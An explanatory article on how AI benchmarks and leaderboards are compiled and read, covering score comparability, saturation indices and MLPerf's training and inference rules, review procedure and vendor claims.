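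A leaderboard site mostly reflects what researchers found worth testing, which may differ from what other people need. In an earlier study, Ott's group compared what doctors and other clinicians wanted from AI with the available medical benchmarks. The clinicians most urgently wanted help with documentation and administration, which no benchmark tested.

### Why two scores in one table may not be comparable

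Imagine an ImageNet leaderboard with two correct entries. One classifier was trained only on ImageNet's training images and scores 80%. The other was also trained on 300 million photographs from the web, with ten times the computing power, and scores 84%. Someone who wants to use a finished model can reasonably choose the second. But a researcher cannot tell whether its design is better, because the first design might have reached 85% with the same data and computing power, and the result tuple doesn't record either one.

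Tuning causes a similar problem. Developers often try many settings for their own model and take the rival's score from an old paper, whose authors may have tried only a few. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on language models that anyone can download. Developers reran rival models under a single setup in only eight of the reports, and in only one did they disclose all three of the mix of training data, the amount of training text and the computing power. The reports made 73 claims about a new design or training method. For 19 of these, the developers had tested the model with and without the new part while keeping size and data the same. For another 20, they had changed other things at the same time, and the remaining 34 had no comparison. Two language models did the coding and a third settled their disagreements, so the exact counts may be off by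 a few. Türkoğlu also cites earlier work by Narang and colleagues, who tested many proposed improvements to the Transformer, the standard design of language models, in one shared program. Most of them did not improve performance there.

Reusing a test set inflates the best score even if every team is honest. Suppose 20 teams each build a system that would answer 90% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a score, is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 points. If the systems' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score around 91.8% on average, and the leaderboard would record that as the state of the art even though no system is better than 90%. In practice, systems tend to fail on the same questions, which shrinks the effect, but developers enlarge it when they look at test scores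 while choosing settings, as do test questions that end up in the training data.

A model's score can change with the testing procedure, sometimes by a lot. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists three published results for Alibaba's model Qwen3.5-122B on AIME 25, a set of 30 questions from a US mathematics competition: 92.92, 90.36 and 89.48. The highest and lowest differ by about one question. The gap is larger for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which scores 58.29 on the benchmark Multi-challenge in a report by NVIDIA but 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. On many leaderboards, 13 points would separate the top model from one in the middle.

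*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, suggests that such disagreements are common. It gathered about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. And 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Benchmark names can also hide differences. A score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" turned out to come from MATH-500, a smaller set of questions.

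Agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, add another source of variation because they run inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes papers that report the same benchmark with different scaffolds without specifying which version they used, and papers that report results from part of a test as if they covered all of it. Two methods can also have the same accuracy while one processes a thousand times as much text and so costs far more.

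A collector cannot rerun every test but can at least record where each score came from. *Rufus-Air* pairs its table of public results with a companion table that marks whether each score came from the developer, a rival or a leaderboard. It leaves out scores reported without a benchmark version, even the developer's own. This loses a few entries but keeps readers from comparing scores on different versions of a test. The first fields to add to a new record would probably be the benchmark version, the source of the score, any extra training data and, for agents, the scaffold.

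### Measuring progress from a series of best scores

If the scores are comparable, the next difficulty is that benchmarks use different scales. Five points of accuracy on one test may be harder to gain than 20 on another. Ott and colleagues wanted to put thousands of benchmarks on one map, so they expressed each new record as a share of the whole recorded gain:

r = (new best score − previous best score) ÷ (last best score − first best score)

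If a benchmark's successive records are 60, 66, 72 and 75, the total gain is 75 − 60 = 15 points. Each improvement's share of that gain, r, is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4 for the first, 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4 for the second and 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 for the third. These shares always add up to 1. The first score has no r because there is no earlier record to compare it with.

The formula has no term for the highest possible score. Records of 60, 60.6, 61.2 and 61.5 also give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, although the models have hardly improved. The first series gives the same numbers whether the ceiling is 100, which leaves 25 points to gain, or 76 because of wrong labels in the test, which leaves one. Measuring the share of the remaining distance that each record covers would take the ceiling into account. With a ceiling of 100, the step from 72 to 75 covers 3 of 28 points, or 11%. With a ceiling of 76, it covers 3 of 4 points, or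 75%. But this measure needs a realistic ceiling for each benchmark, and the researchers decided against working these out because it would have been impractical for thousands of benchmarks.

A new record changes all the earlier values on the map. If someone now scores 90, the whole gain becomes 30 points and the improvements become 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, so the earlier steps shrink to half their size. Missing results can also make a step look larger than it was. If the site had missed the score of 66, the series would be 60, 72 and 75, and the first improvement would be 0.8. With coverage of around a third, some of the sudden jumps on the map are probably two or three ordinary steps with the results in between missing.

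The researchers also used a neural network to group whole curves by shape. They included only series with at least five records over at least a year. This left 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks, about a sixth of the total.

| Shape | Series | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

ImageNet is an example of steady growth. The program rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 before sorting them, so the groups describe only the timing of the gains. A curve in the second group may have flattened at 98% or at 55%. It may have flattened because the test had nothing left to measure, because methods had stopped improving, or because researchers had moved on to something else. The third group shows that a flat curve may not stay flat. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on benchmarks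 is rather unpredictable, with unexpected bursts.

### How many tests have worn out

By 2026, research on saturation had moved from image classifiers to large language models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 text benchmarks, most of which appear repeatedly in large developers' reports. It defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may again show clear differences. The definition leaves out human performance because models can pass the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another.

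To measure this, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test with n questions:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n )

index = exp( −((s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE)² )

SE is the uncertainty of the gap between the two scores. The index is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with SE, and close to 0 if it is large. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached at least 0.7, and 14 of these reached at least 0.9.

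The ordinary formula for the standard error (SE) divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues used √n to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. For example, if the best model scores 92% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth best scores 90%, using √n treats the test as if it had 32 questions. The SE is then 7.2 points and the index is 0.93, which is very high. Using n gives an SE of 1.3 points and an index of 0.09, which is low. Switching from √n to n kept the ranking of the 60 benchmarks mostly the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the headline finding that nearly half are saturated.

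The index has the same weakness as the relative-improvement formula. Because the ceiling is unknown, it uses the best score so far instead. If the top two figures in the example were 42% and 40%, the index would be 0.97, even higher than before, although the models get more than half of the questions wrong. The authors acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low, and that such a benchmark may become useful again when better models arrive. It is therefore worth looking at the scores themselves before writing that a test has worn out.

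Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, though with so few benchmarks the difference could be due to chance. Larger tests had lower values, partly because a larger n makes SE smaller in the formula. Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to be sure. Expert-written benchmarks held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The authors recommend larger tests, regular updates, published error margins and a rule, set in advance, for when to retire a benchmark.

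Saturation can also be good news, since top models that all score near the ceiling on a valid test may have mastered the task it measures. But scores can also plateau because the test is flawed. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions, so a model could fix those bugs correctly without raising its score.

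## How an MLPerf round measures hardware

Papers with Code scores came from research groups that each ran their tests in their own way. MLPerf has far fewer tests, and all entrants in its stricter division do the same work. This is hard to arrange for training, because two computers can train the same model for an hour and produce versions of different quality.

### Why training is hard to time

Training software works through the examples in batches and adjusts the model's numbers after each batch. A full pass through the training data is an epoch. If the model has to reach a fixed quality, then

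time to train ≈ epochs needed × time per epoch

Shortcuts that speed up each epoch can increase the number of epochs needed or keep the model from reaching the target. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. Done naively, this keeps training from reaching a good result, but a correction called loss scaling solves the problem. Training with 8-bit numbers generally failed with the methods of the time.

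Shortcuts also interact. Stanford DAWN's *Introducing DAWNBench* (2017) mentions two techniques that each made training about three times as fast on a small set of handwritten digits, and asks whether using both would make it nine times as fast. Experiments by Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues in *DAWNBench* suggest that it often would not, because combining optimisations could give smaller speed-ups and less accurate models.

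Batch size matters most for big systems, which divide each batch among many chips and need large batches to keep them all busy. With a larger batch, the software adjusts the model fewer times per epoch, and the model usually needs more epochs. According to Mattson and colleagues, ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs in the first MLPerf round with batches of about 4,000 images, but could need more than 80 with batches of about 16,000. That is roughly 30% more computation for the same result.

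Coleman and colleagues compared official MLPerf entries to measure how much speed larger systems lose by needing more epochs to train. For ResNet-50, a system of 80 servers processed images 28.2 times as fast as a single server but needed 82 epochs instead of 63, so it trained the model only 21.6 times as fast. For the translation model Transformer, a system of 24 servers had 10.9 times the throughput of one server but needed six epochs instead of two, so it trained the model only 3.6 times as fast.

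Identical runs take different times because the model starts from random numbers and sees the examples in random order. The largest Transformer entry needed 7.2 epochs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Each epoch took 56.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The hardware's speed was therefore very consistent, and nearly all the variation came from how many epochs the model needed. Fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, does not always remove this variation. Mattson and colleagues fixed it for MiniGo, a model that plays Go, and the runs still varied considerably.

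Finally, entrants cannot all run the same program. A program for NVIDIA's GPUs will not run on Google's TPUs, and software frameworks differ even in basic steps. Caffe and PyTorch use slightly different formulas for one common way of adjusting a model, and their results diverge when the size of the adjustments changes during training. Contest organisers therefore have to specify the work and let entrants write their own code.

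### What DAWNBench tried

DAWNBench, the Stanford contest that preceded MLPerf, dealt with the trade-off between speed and quality by timing how long a model took to train to a set accuracy. For ImageNet, this was 93% top-5 accuracy on the validation images. DAWNBench also compared the cost of training on rented computers, and the time and cost of using a trained model. The first deadline was in April 2018, and groups including Google, Intel and the teaching group fast.ai sent optimised entries. The best trained an ImageNet model in under 30 minutes. The record on Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* page is now 2 minutes 38 seconds, set by Alibaba in March 2020.

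Entrants could choose any model, training method, software and hardware. The resulting tables are useful to someone who just wants an accurate classifier quickly or cheaply. For example, a training run cost $14.42 on Alibaba's 16-machine system and $7.43 on one machine of the same type. But the tables are a poor guide to hardware. In the table for classifying a single image, the first-place system took 0.07 milliseconds with ResNet26d, and the second-place system took 0.39 milliseconds with ResNet101, a much deeper model. The chips and software also differed, so nobody can tell from the table how much of the gap was due to the chip.

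The freedom also meant that recorded times could depend partly on luck. Some entries from fast.ai began training on small images and enlarged them as training went on, which saves a lot of time. When Coleman and colleagues ran two of these entries five times each, one reached the accuracy target in four runs and the other in three.

The measure itself was more reliable. For nearly all the DAWNBench and MLPerf entries that Coleman and colleagues examined, training time varied between runs by less than 14% of the mean. A system twice as fast as another is therefore easy to identify, but a lead of 10% in single runs may be chance. They also tested whether engineers had tuned their entries to the quirks of the public validation images. The fast models did about as well as ordinary ones on 2,864 newly collected photographs. An optimised MLPerf version of ResNet-50, for example, scored 77.6%, and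 a standard version scored 77.4%.

MLPerf kept DAWNBench's measure, time to train, but removed most of the freedom that entrants had. In a 2020 talk, Mattson and colleagues called time to train only the "least bad choice" because it is expensive to use and varies a lot. Stanford stopped accepting DAWNBench entries on 27 March 2020 to concentrate efforts on MLPerf.

### Choosing the tests and the targets

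Work on a round typically starts about seven months before entries are due, according to the procedural rules MLCommons publishes for all its MLPerf suites. Twenty-eight weeks before the deadline, the working group decides how many tests it can handle. Two weeks later, it picks subject areas to add or drop, adding at most two per round. A task force then drafts each new test. An advisory board, which exists to get opinions from people not entering the round, has to approve it. The code is complete 16 weeks before the deadline and final four weeks before it.

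The organisers wanted the first training suite, version 0.5, to cover the main commercial and research uses of AI but be small enough for entrants to afford. They settled on seven tests.

| Task | Data | Model | Quality target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | ImageNet | ResNet-50 v1.5 | 74.9% top-1 accuracy |
| Object detection, light | COCO 2017 | SSD-ResNet-34 | 21.2 mAP |
| Object detection and outlining, heavy | COCO 2017 | Mask R-CNN | 37.7 for boxes, 33.9 for outlines |
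| Translation, recurrent | WMT16 English–German | GNMT | 21.8 BLEU |
| Translation, nonrecurrent | WMT17 English–German | Transformer | 25.0 BLEU |
| Recommendation | MovieLens-20M | NCF | 0.635 HR@10 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | Games the model plays against itself | MiniGo | 40.0% of professional moves predicted |

mAP (mean average precision) measures how well a model finds and labels the objects in a picture. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one written by a person. HR@10 is the share of cases in which the right item is among the model's ten recommendations. The target for outlines appears as 39.9 elsewhere in the paper by Mattson and colleagues, but this is a misprint, since MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page also has 33.9.

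The suite had two translation models because they placed different demands on a computer. GNMT was the only test of a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. The recommendation test was less successful because its public dataset was small enough to fit entirely in a chip's fast memory, unlike a real internet company's data. The organisers planned to replace the dataset.

The organisers set the quality targets close to the best known results for each model, but slightly below some published figures so that every software framework could reach them reliably. Lower targets would have made the round cheaper, but accuracy fluctuates more early in training. In five identical ResNet-50 runs, the first 30 epochs were much noisier than the later ones. Lower targets would also have let through shortcuts whose damage appears only late in training. The organisers raised some targets in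 the next round, for instance to 75.9% for ResNet-50.

### What entrants may change

For each test, MLPerf supplies a reference implementation, a working program that defines the model and the training procedure exactly. It isn't optimised for speed, so its running time isn't a useful measure of the hardware. Entrants in the closed division can rewrite it for their hardware as long as the mathematics stays the same.

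Submitters also have to adjust some settings, since a large system needs larger batches and a different learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Finding good settings takes many training runs, and a company with thousands of spare chips could search more thoroughly than a small one. MLPerf therefore allows changes only to listed settings and limits their values. For ResNet-50 in version 0.5, these were the batch size and the learning rate schedule. The rules are still tight: according to AMD's account of its version 5.1 entry, a newer language model test has three adjustable settings, which are batch size, learning rate and the length of the warm-up at the start.

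### The clock and the score

The clock starts when the system first touches any training or validation data and stops when the model reaches the target on the validation data. The measured time excludes some preparation, including system startup, because how long a large computer takes to start depends on how its owner manages it. It also excludes converting the data to a convenient file format, which people normally do once for many training runs. But entrants may not move work that belongs in the timed run into this step, for example by preparing differently cropped copies of each image in advance.

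The third exclusion is up to 20 minutes for creating the model, including the time some frameworks spend compiling the program. MLPerf's public datasets are small enough that large systems can finish a test in minutes, so compile time would matter far more than on a big industrial job. For example, a system that compiled for 15 minutes and trained for 8 would have a reported time of 8 minutes. If it compiled for 25 minutes, the 5 minutes over the limit would count, and its reported time would be 13 minutes.

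Entrants run each test several times. In the early rounds, the image tests needed five runs, which Mattson and colleagues chose so that 90% of entries from the same system would be within 5% of one another. The other tests needed ten runs to get within 10%. MLPerf drops the fastest and the slowest run and averages the rest. Suppose five runs take 10.0, 10.2, 10.3, 10.6 and 12.0 minutes:

plain mean = (10.0 + 10.2 + 10.3 + 10.6 + 12.0) ÷ 5 = 10.62

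MLPerf score = (10.2 + 10.3 + 10.6) ÷ 3 = 10.37

One unlucky run adds a quarter of a minute to the plain mean but doesn't affect the score, because the slowest run is dropped. If the fourth run had also taken 12.0 minutes, only one of the two slow runs would be dropped, and the score would be 10.83.

The number of runs now varies more between benchmarks. In version 3.0, Dell Technologies lists 40 runs for medical image segmentation but three for the large language model. Dropping the fastest and slowest of three runs leaves only the middle one.

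Some noise remains after averaging. MLCommons estimates it very roughly at ±2.5% for image tests and ±5% for the others. A score of 10.37 minutes on an image test therefore represents a range of about 10.1 to 10.6 minutes, and a competing system that scores 10.5 is not clearly slower.

MLCommons also adjusts the time of any entry that reaches the target in fewer epochs than the reference implementation takes with the same settings. It scales the time up to match the reference's epoch count. For example, if the reference takes 40 epochs and an entry finishes in 38 epochs and 9.5 minutes, the entry's time becomes 9.5 × 40 ÷ 38 = 10.0 minutes. Without this rule, an entrant could gain from a lucky seed or a small, unnoticed change to the model.

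### Review by competitors

An entry consists of a description of the system, the log of every run and the code needed to repeat the runs. The logs record the time of each important stage, the quality measurements and the settings. Entrants upload all this in encrypted form, so nobody can see a rival's results before the deadline. The rules allow a 60-minute grace period, to be advertised "as little as possible".

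For the next three weeks, the entrants check one another's work:

1. In the first week, they read the code and file objections, citing the offending lines and the rule that these break. Each entrant has to review at least one other entry.
2. In the second week, the accused entrants reply and a review committee decides.
3. In the third week, entrants fix their code, and everyone can borrow settings.

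Results come out on the Wednesday of the fourth week after the submission deadline. Entries for Training version 2.1, for example, were due on 14 October 2022, and MLCommons published the results on 9 November.

The review committee consists mainly of the competitors. If they cannot reach what the rules call "grudging consensus", they vote, with one vote per organisation. Members may vote even on objections to their own entries. A chair who has not entered the round can break a tie, and the last resort is a random number generator. MLCommons defends this as a balance of interests, since anyone competent to judge the code probably works for a competitor. Rivals also have a strong motive to find mistakes. But the procedure would do little about a practice that most entrants shared, and outsiders cannot check how well it works because the objections and votes are confidential.

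Borrowing is meant to keep differences in tuning from deciding a comparison between chips. An entrant can rerun a test with a rival's settings and submit the new time, but cannot change anything else. This improved several entries in the first two rounds. Borrowed settings mostly worked when the two systems were of similar size, even if their chips, software and number formats differed.

Entrants can withdraw some or all of their results until the Wednesday of the third week, 19 days after the deadline. By then they have seen everyone else's results. The published table leaves out withdrawn results, and there is no public list of them. This is probably the biggest gap in the procedure for anyone who wants to know how a typical system performs.

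During the review, the committee can waive a mistake that changes performance by less than 2% and does not affect the order of competitors. The code and logs become public with the results, and any member of MLCommons can then object to a mistake if fixing it would lower performance by more than 5%. If the objection passes a first screening, an investigator without a conflict of interest looks into it. MLCommons keeps a log of results that it has changed or invalidated.

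### Divisions, categories and the missing overall score

Everything so far applies mainly to the closed division. In the open division, entrants must use the same data and quality measure but can change the model and training method, as they could in DAWNBench. An open result can show that a new idea works, but it shows little about the hardware because a smaller model might explain the whole gain.

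Each result also has a category for how available the system is to customers. Available systems must have a price, and the maker must have sold or rented at least one to an outside customer. Preview systems are not yet on the market but must be by the next round, or by the first round after 140 days if that is later. The maker must then enter the system again and match its earlier performance, or MLCommons marks the preview result as invalid. The third category, now called research, development or internal, is for prototypes and other systems that nobody else can buy. It has also included ordinary chips in larger numbers than customers can get. Available systems in the closed division are a good starting point for buyers, while the other categories can give an idea of where hardware is heading.

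MLPerf has never combined the tests into one score. Mattson and colleagues argue that any average implies weights, and that no set of weights suits every user. Suppose system A trains an image model in 10 minutes and a translation model in 40, while system B takes 20 minutes for each. B has the better average, but a company that only works with images should buy A. Results are also missing for many systems, because entrants choose which tests to run and some chips are designed only for certain tasks. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts With Leading Performance* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's was the only platform with results on every test in Training version 6.1, published on 16 November 2026. An overall score that required every test would therefore have ranked only that platform.

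### Timing a finished model

Most people who use AI do so only through inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. The speed that matters to them depends on how requests arrive. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes four arrival patterns, chosen after a survey of vendors and customers.

| Pattern | How requests arrive | What MLPerf reported in 2019 | Example |
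|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One at a time, each after the last is finished | Time within which 90% of requests finish | Autocomplete on a phone |
| Multistream | A group at fixed intervals | Number of streams the system can keep up with | Car with several cameras |
| Server | At random | Requests per second within a time limit | Translation website |
| Offline | All at once | Items per second | Sorting a photo collection |

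A chip is most efficient when it processes many items together. This is easy in the offline pattern, where all the items are available at the start, but a website cannot keep its first visitor waiting until enough others arrive. In the server pattern, a system had 15 milliseconds to classify an image with ResNet-50 and 250 milliseconds to translate a sentence. At most 1% of image requests and 3% of translations could take longer.

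Every system that Reddi and colleagues compared had lower throughput under these limits than offline. The drop was between 3% and 35% for ResNet-50 and between 39% and 55% for the translation model. A vendor's offline figure is therefore a poor guide to how many visitors a website could serve, and subtracting a fixed percentage can't correct it because the loss depends on both the system and the model.

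Checking a limit for the slowest 1% takes a lot of requests. Reddi and colleagues used the same formula that pollsters use for sample sizes:

margin = (1 − 0.99) ÷ 20 = 0.0005

requests = 2.576² × 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 262,742

The value 2.576 corresponds to 99% confidence. MLPerf rounded the result up to 270,336 queries. Entrants ran the server test five times and reported the worst result. This rule is stricter than the one for training, which drops the slowest run.

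Quality limits apply here too, since engineers often speed up a finished model by storing its numbers less precisely. In most tests, the compressed model had to keep 99% of the accuracy of the 32-bit original. ResNet-50 scores 76.46%, so the compressed version needed at least 75.70%. The organisers loosened the limits for two small models designed for phones because 99% was too hard to reach.

Entrants could not retrain the model to recover lost accuracy or store answers to repeated questions. Real services do store answers, but the test datasets were so small that a large system could have held all of them in memory. Preparing the input, such as decoding an image file, did not count towards the measured time. Reddi and colleagues admit that a complete test would include it, but they found no method that would be fair to every type of device.

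MLPerf provides the program that sends the requests and records the time, so entrants cannot use their own timing code. The program also helps to catch cheating. One test compares a system's speed on repeated items with its speed on items that are all different, and a system that is much faster on the repeated ones is probably storing answers. Another test changes the random seed to check whether an entrant has optimised for the official sequence of requests.

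In the first round, in October 2019, these checks and the reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed results, even though the entrants were professional engineers who knew that their competitors would read the code. Some systems missed the accuracy or time limits, and some entrants had misread the rules. MLPerf published 166 of these results.

The tests have changed since then, though some have kept their names. *Performance Characterization of using Quantization for DNN Inference on Edge Devices* (2023) describes a multistream test that sends items in groups of eight, each group as soon as the last is finished, and reports the time within which 99% of the groups are done. A lower result is therefore better, whereas the 2019 version counted streams and a higher result was better, so a chart that joined the two would be meaningless.

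### What vendors may say about their results

Companies enter MLPerf partly for publicity, and MLCommons has some control over how they advertise their results because it owns the MLPerf trademark. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who publishes a result to name the organisation that submitted it, the test and its version number, and the system. A footnote must give the result's division and identification number so that readers can look it up. A company can also run the tests privately and publish the score without review, but it has to label the score "unverified" and wait until two weeks after the official results.

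A company may compare an MLPerf result only with other MLPerf results from versions that MLCommons considers compatible. It must state any difference between the results in division, category or number of chips. If it combines several tests into its own score, it must explain the method and cannot call the score official.

When companies that submit results compare energy efficiency, they may use only the power measured for the whole system with MLPerf's own method. An example in the guidelines shows why. One server processes 1,000 images per second and draws 500 watts, and another processes 900 and draws 400. This gives 2 and 2.25 images per second per watt, a lead of about 13% for the second server. Dividing instead by the rated power of the servers' accelerators, 250 and 150 watts, would give 4 and 6, a lead of 50%.

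If MLCommons finds that a claim breaks the rules, the company has three business days to take it down. MLCommons can also demand a public correction, ban the company from future rounds or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. These rules mostly prevent false statements, but a company can still choose which true statements to make.

The announcements of 16 November 2026 are typical. Koparkar, writing for NVIDIA, says that the company "swept" every training test and that its new Vera Rubin system delivered "up to" twice the performance. "Swept" does not show how many rivals there were in each test, and "up to" refers to the best case. Google (2026) says that it published ten results on its own Ironwood TPUs and on NVIDIA GPUs, so a row under Google's name may not describe a Google chip. In both cases, the results table has the details a buyer needs, under system, number of accelerators,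 division and category.

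## Reading MLPerf results as a trend

One MLPerf round compares systems at a single date, so measuring a rate of progress means comparing rounds. Mattson and colleagues did this for the first two training rounds, versions 0.5 and 0.6, which were six months apart and ran on the same hardware. The best time for a 16-chip system improved by a factor of 1.3 on average, although the organisers had raised three of the quality targets. The fastest entries also came from larger systems, with 5.5 times as many chips as before. (The paper's text gives 5.5 as the average, while a caption gives it as the maximum.)

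Engineers made systems of the same size 1.3 times as fast. If the larger systems, with 5.5 times as many chips, had gained as much per chip and lost no efficiency from the added chips, the fastest times would have improved by a factor of about seven (1.3 × 5.5). Someone who looked only at those times might then have concluded that AI chips had become seven times as fast in half a year, although the chips had not changed.

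Hardware progress is usually measured against Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over m months this gives a factor of 2^(m ÷ 24), or 1.19 for six months. The 16-chip systems improved by more than that with no added transistors, which shows that changes in software and rules can improve results faster than Moore's law for a while. Full-scale times are hard to compare with Moore's law because they also depend on how many chips a company connects.

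### Separating the causes

A better time can come from better chips, better software, a larger system or a change in the rules. The number of chips is the easiest cause to remove:

old time ÷ new time = (new chips ÷ old chips) × gain per chip

Equivalently, one can multiply the number of chips by the minutes they ran and compare these chip-minutes between rounds. The table does this for the five tests common to versions 5.1 and 6.0, using the fastest times NVIDIA listed in November 2025 and June 2026.

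| Test | November 2025 | June 2026 | Fastest time | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, large language model | 10 min on 5,120 GPUs | 7.07 min on 8,192 | 1.41 times as fast | 13% more |
| Llama 3.1 8B, small language model | 5.2 min on 512 | 4.46 min on 1,024 | 1.17 times as fast | 72% more |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA, adapting a finished model | 0.40 min on 512 | 0.40 min on 512 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
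| FLUX.1, image generation | 12.5 min on 1,152 | 17.1 min on 512 | 37% longer | 39% fewer |
| DLRM-DCNv2, recommendation | 0.71 min on 64 | 0.67 min on 64 | 1.06 times as fast | 6% fewer |

The fastest times improved on both Llama 3.1 tests and got worse on FLUX.1, but GPU-minutes rose on both Llama 3.1 tests and fell on FLUX.1. The new Llama 3.1 records came from larger systems that used their chips less efficiently. Nobody matched the earlier FLUX.1 record because the largest new entry had fewer than half as many GPUs as the system that set it. The change for DLRM-DCNv2 is hardly larger than the noise of about 5% that MLCommons estimates for tests of this kind.

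The effect of software is easiest to see when the chip and the number of chips stay the same. With 512 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the time for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 5.2 to 4.64 minutes over seven months, a 12% speedup, and Llama 2 70B LoRA did not improve. On DeepSeek-V3, a test that was new in version 6.0, NVIDIA reports that software raised the speed of the same GPU from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion calculations per second within three months, a factor of 1.27. The two older tests suggest that software gains shrink once engineers have worked on a test for some time, so it would be a mistake to compound this gain into an annual rate of 2.6 times (1.27⁴).

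Inference can improve faster. According to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, new software made NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra systems up to 2.7 times as fast within six months at running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario. At constant running costs, a 2.7-fold speedup cuts the cost of each answer by about 63%.

Training settings can matter even more than software. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of entrants' own statements, the server maker HPE reports training Llama 3.1 405B on one rack of 72 GPUs in 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, cut this to 158 minutes, and smaller batches then cut it to 50. HPE entered these runs in the open division. If the rules changed to allow such settings in the closed division, the faster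 times would look like a big improvement in hardware.

For the second round, the organisers allowed LARS, a training method that helps ResNet-50 learn from very large batches, which made bigger systems practical. They also rewrote the reference program for the Go-playing model in a faster language. Mattson and colleagues attribute some of the improvement between the rounds to rule changes and better benchmark code, but believe that much of it reached ordinary users through the underlying software. They do not quantify either part.

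### What "per accelerator" hides

Dividing by the number of chips corrects some very misleading comparisons. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) sets NVIDIA's 4.46 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B against 58.63 minutes for the nearest alternative, and calls this a 13.1-fold lead. NVIDIA's system had 1,024 GPUs and the other, built on AMD chips, had 16. The article's own charts allow a fairer comparison between systems with eight GPUs each:

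| Eight GPUs | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 70B LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 63.5 min | 5.6 min |
| NVIDIA GB200 (Blackwell) | 82.2 min | 7.9 min |
| AMD MI355X | 86.8 min | 8.3 min |

AMD's chip took 37% longer than the GB300 on the first test and 47% longer on the second. It took only about 5% longer than the GB200 on both, which is roughly the size of the noise.

Comparing small systems leaves out the ability to connect many chips, which still has some value. On FLUX.1, 512 of AMD's older MI300X GPUs took 74.4 minutes, longer than 32 GB300s took. AMD's statement for the same round describes the 512-GPU entry as "matching" NVIDIA's largest on that test. The two systems had the same number of GPUs, but NVIDIA's was more than four times as fast.

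Chips also differ in price and power use. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, compared two NVIDIA chips on Llama 2 70B LoRA and found that the GH200 took 30–35% longer than the H200. But the GH200 drew about 510 watts and the H200 about 700, so the GH200 used slightly less energy per run. NVIDIA attributes the GB300's lead over the GB200 to more memory and a larger power budget. Part of the speedup per accelerator from one generation to the next can therefore come from higher power use, and a buyer who is short of electricity should look for results with power measurements.

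### A worked example of scaling

In MLPerf Training 6.0, published on 16 June 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave submitted results for three sizes of the same GB300 system on DeepSeek-V3, an open language model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants load a partly trained copy of the model and train it until a measure of its prediction error falls to 3.6 (MLCommons 2026), so a time of two minutes covers only a short stretch of training. These times don't support NVIDIA's claim that such results let companies compress months of training into minutes or hours.

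CoreWeave gives its times as 5.54, 3.09 and 2.02 minutes. MLCommons prints entrants' statements without endorsing them, but the results that Wccftech charted agree, and they include two smaller GB300 systems from other entrants. Perfect scaling would halve the time whenever the number of GPUs doubled. The efficiency of a larger system is

(minutes × GPUs for the small system) ÷ (minutes × GPUs for the large system)

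For the step from 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs, this is (5.54 × 2,048) ÷ (3.09 × 4,096) = 0.90.

| GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes | Efficiency against 2,048 GPUs | Efficiency against 256 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 33.43 | 8,600 | | 100% |
| 512 | 17.52 | 9,000 | | 95% |
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,300 | 100% | 75% |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,700 | 90% | 68% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 | 69% | 52% |

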